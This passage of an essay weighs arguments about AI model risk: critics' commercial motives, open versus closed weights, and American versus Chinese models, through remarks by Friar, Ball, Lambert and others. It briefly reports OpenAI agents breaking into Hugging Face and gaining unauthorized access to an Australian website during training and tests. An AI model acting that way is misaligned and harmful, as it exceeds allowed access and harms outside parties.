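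In *Hats off to 'whataboutism' for exposing Western hypocrisy*, published in the South China Morning Post, Lo defends answering criticism by pointing to the critic's own behaviour. He grants that this may be self-serving but thinks it often supplies context that people need. His point is fair when the question is whether to trust the critic or punish the accused, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a model is safe.

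### "The critic profits"

A commercial interest is a reason to check a claim, and how much it matters depends on whether anyone else can check. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that a rival's model does or doesn't have a serious flaw. A competitor would announce the flaw in 90% of cases where it exists and, because the claim is good for business, in 60% of cases where it doesn't. An independent tester would report it in 90% and 10% of cases. These figures are invented too. After hearing the claim, the reader should put the probability of the flaw at:

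Competitor: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%

Independent tester: 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 90%

A competitor's claim is weak evidence, but if the competitor also publishes a test that others can repeat, its motive soon stops mattering. For example, Anthropic warned about the hacking ability of GLM-5.3, and CAISI and Irregular reached similar conclusions.

A company's interests can also affect which facts it mentions. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published an account that, Fortune (2026) points out, ended with a pitch for OpenAI's products and for a programme that gives selected companies access to its models for cyber defence. The pitch gives readers reason to look for other accounts, though it doesn't make OpenAI's false.

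Lambert, writing about Kimi K3 in July, says that developers have a reason to exaggerate what their models can do, and their competitors have a reason to exaggerate the dangers. He wants governments and other independent bodies to build up their own capacity to test models quickly. This would help more than arguing about motives, because almost everyone who knows enough to criticize these models works for a company or government with something to gain.

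### "There is no alternative"

If this is true, it defeats the advice to switch. Aikin relates such replies to the principle, which many philosophers accept, that people ought to do something only if they can. In March 2026, an American start-up could fairly have told Congress that no domestic open-weight model was as good and cheap as Kimi. The House committees later agreed that American companies lacked a competitive alternative.

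A lack of alternatives to Kimi doesn't answer the claim that it has a fault. The model still needs testing, and if it does have a fault, the lack of alternatives is a reason to fix it, limit what it can do, or pay someone to build another model.

The reply also goes out of date quickly. Anyone who made it about laptop models before Thinking Machines released Inkling 2 Mini in November would now have to reconsider it. Even when the reply is true in general, it is often false for a particular user, because many tasks don't need the best model.

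### "The fault belongs to openness"

Guillaume Princen, who runs Anthropic's business outside the United States, told Bloomberg in October that open models carry more risk "by definition" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's international chief says open models carry more risk by definition*). If he is right, the added risk comes from openness rather than country of origin.

Some of this follows from the definition, since nobody can recall published weights. But the total risk also depends on what the model can do. A small open model is of little use to a hacker even without safeguards, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were OpenAI's own closed models. Wei (2026) concludes in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that closed models aren't inherently safer. That is correct, but we can't tell from one incident which kind is safer on average.

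In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi estimated a chance of around 10% that people would regret the release of K3's weights, and around 2% that it would prove a serious mistake. These are one person's guesses, but they apply to a particular model with particular abilities, so people can dispute them without first agreeing on whether openness is good.

If a model is dangerous because anyone can remove its safeguards, blaming openness is a good answer to the claim that it is dangerous because it is Chinese. Blaming openness is irrelevant when the fault has another cause, as with R1's refusals to write code for Falun Gong. The Western open-weight models in CrowdStrike's test rarely refused.

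This reply also favours one country. It counts equally against Kimi and Ergo, but a user who accepts it will probably buy a closed model, and the best closed models are American. IT之家's *Anthropic国际业务负责人普兰森：开放式AI模型比我们的模型风险更高* (2026) adds that Princen is responsible for Anthropic's sales abroad and often tells companies that the more capable models are worth their price.

### Friar and the Global Times

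A few hours after Princen's interview, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, spoke at the same summit in Dublin. *OpenAI's CFO says firms using Chinese AI models are risking security* (Constantin, 2026) quotes her advice to companies: "We think you want to be on more Western models on the cyber front". Her advice compares Western models with Chinese ones, so she needs evidence about both.

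The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied the next day with *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026), in which the industry expert Xiang Ligang says that commercial competition is "undoubtedly" a factor in Friar's remarks. The article also notes that OpenAI sees cybersecurity as a possible source of growth. These are good reasons not to take Friar's word for it, but they don't show that she is wrong. Global Times also has an interest, since it belongs to a government that promotes Chinese models.

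The article also lists OpenAI's security failures, including the attack on Hugging Face and an agent that gained unauthorized access to an Australian public website. These failures are more relevant to Friar's claim, which compared Western and Chinese models, than they would be to a complaint about DeepSeek alone. But the faults differ, because Friar was warning companies about the models they use, while OpenAI's models attacked outsiders during the company's training and tests. A bank could reasonably worry about both and still want to know which model is harder to hijack.

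The article's best point is that companies should look at how they deploy a model, what data it can reach and who has access to it, rather than at whether it is "Chinese" or "Western". The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) similarly warns policymakers against sorting models into good and bad by country. The article also argues that there isn't enough technical evidence to assume that Western models are inherently safer. That claim is only about inherent safety, and CAISI's tests did find the closed American models harder to hijack than DeepSeek's and Z.ai's, which gives Friar some support. Neither the article nor Friar, in the remarks it quotes, mentions these tests.

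Friar's advice works less well for network defenders. Constantin reports that commercial American models wouldn't analyse the July attack, so Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to review more than 17,000 actions. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story, describes fears that such restrictions will drive customers to Chinese rivals.

The News International's *Chinese AI model's role in OpenAI probe raises concerns over US guardrails* (2026) reported the same worry to readers in Pakistan. A bank in Karachi may find it harder than one in New York to get into OpenAI's programme for trusted companies, so it could have more reason to keep a Chinese model for this work. On the evidence so far, Friar's advice is reasonable for a company that can use a closed service and mainly fears that someone will hijack its agents, but it is too broad as general advice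 about cybersecurity.

### Ball's objection to a world of open weights

Dean Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House before he joined OpenAI. On 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced K3, he posted a list of observations that onusoz (2026) reproduces. He called K3 a very good model and didn't think distillation could explain its performance. His main objection was to open weights in general. If they dominate, he argued, companies will invest less in AI, and the state may end up providing it as a public service. He called this outcome "full AI communism" and a "dystopian hellscape".

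The argument is that competition from inference providers lowers what developers earn from each new model, so investors put less money into the next one, and governments have to pay for training if nobody else does. Lambert agrees that investment would fall but welcomes this, because he thinks slower progress would give society more time to deal with new capabilities and would leave less power with a few companies.

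The step from lower profits to state provision is the weakest in the argument. Nvidia and Amazon already pay for open models to support their other businesses. thezvi mentions Android, which Google gives away for its own reasons, as a similar case, though he doubts that this approach could pay for AI at current levels of investment. Ball also wrote that every advocate of open weights he had met ultimately conceded that open weights lead to state provision. Lambert, a prominent advocate, thinks the comparison with communism "missed the mark".

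Many people answered Ball by saying that he was only defending his employer. But his reasons are public, and anyone can examine them without knowing where he works. He already held similar views in 2024, when he supported American leadership in open-source AI and warned that the most advanced models might one day become too dangerous to publish. This makes it less likely that he adopted the position for OpenAI's benefit, although OpenAI does benefit from it.

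Some readers also mistook Ball's prediction for a recommendation. He guessed that the Trump administration would discourage the use of Chinese models by having agencies issue vague warnings, which "needn't be that well justified". The mistake is understandable, because he had called this the administration's "best strategy". When David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, criticized the post, Ball objected that several departments had already blocked Chinese AI by citing "ill-justified claims of danger". Emil Michael, a Pentagon official, replied with personal insults and one relevant point, that a law Congress passed in 2026 restricted only some uses of DeepSeek.

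Ball's objection applies as much to Ergo and Muse Spark Open as to Kimi, so it doesn't favour American open-weight models over Chinese ones. If people accept it, companies that sell closed models, including his own, benefit.

### Lambert's case for American open models

Lambert concludes instead from the faults of Chinese models that American developers should build better open ones, and he opposes bans on the Chinese ones. He argues that a ban would leave Americans with models that refuse many security tasks while attackers elsewhere use Chinese models to probe American defences. He does want closed models to stay several months ahead of open ones, so that people can prepare before similar abilities become freely available.

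A critic who tells companies to stop using Qwen without naming an alternative leaves them to find a replacement that may be no better. Lambert avoids this common mistake by proposing to add an option. The criticism of Qwen can be sound even before that option exists.

But he also says it matters to him that the best models are American, so that the United States can control the technology's direction and values. That is a reason for Americans to prefer American models, but a hospital in Nairobi would only be exchanging one foreign supplier for another, and American values aren't obviously closer to its patients' values than Chinese ones are.

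People outside the two countries have complained about this. On a panel with Friar, Peng Xiao, who heads the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, worried that Western conversations about AI were becoming "self-referential" while China pursued "ruthless adoption", according to Digital Watch's *Building AI for the Long Term*. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for open-source systems and said that governance must also ensure access for the Global South. His main concern was who gets to use AI at all, which a comparison of American and Chinese faults easily leaves out.

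Such countries could still benefit from Lambert's proposal without sharing his reasons. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that Chinese developers stop publishing good weights, and the same chance for American developers. If the two are independent, the chance that both stop in the same year is:

0.1 × 0.1 = 1%

The real figure would probably be higher, because a serious cyberattack could persuade both governments to restrict open models. Even so, the hospital is better off with two suppliers than with one. Interconnects predicts that governments will take more interest in open models because they won't want to depend on one or a few companies.

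### When criticizing only one side is fair

Someone who criticizes a particular fault on one side doesn't have to mention the other side when doing so would add nothing. A researcher who finds that DeepSeek's models refuse to write code for Falun Gong doesn't need to look for an American group that American models treat the same way. A European lawyer who warns that American sanctions could interrupt a cloud service can leave out Chinese sanctions if the client doesn't use a Chinese service.

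Critics also have good reason to focus on the side they can influence more. An American voter can write to a member of Congress about foreign patients' data under the CLOUD Act but has almost no way to change China's intelligence law. Suppose the Chinese law does twice as much harm, but the voter is 100 times as likely to affect the American one. The voter can then expect to do 50 times as much good by writing about the American law. Choosing to criticise that law therefore doesn't imply that it is worse.

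Critics also differ in what they can safely say. An American can publicly criticize either country's models and government, while a Chinese engineer who criticizes Beijing's content rules takes a much greater risk. The number of published complaints about each side is therefore a poor measure of how many faults each has.

A tester may have the time or the mandate to examine only one country's models. CAISI's results on Chinese influence are useful as long as nobody treats the lack of American results as evidence that American models have no comparable problem. One-sided criticism becomes unfair when a critic recommends the other side's models without running the same test on them.
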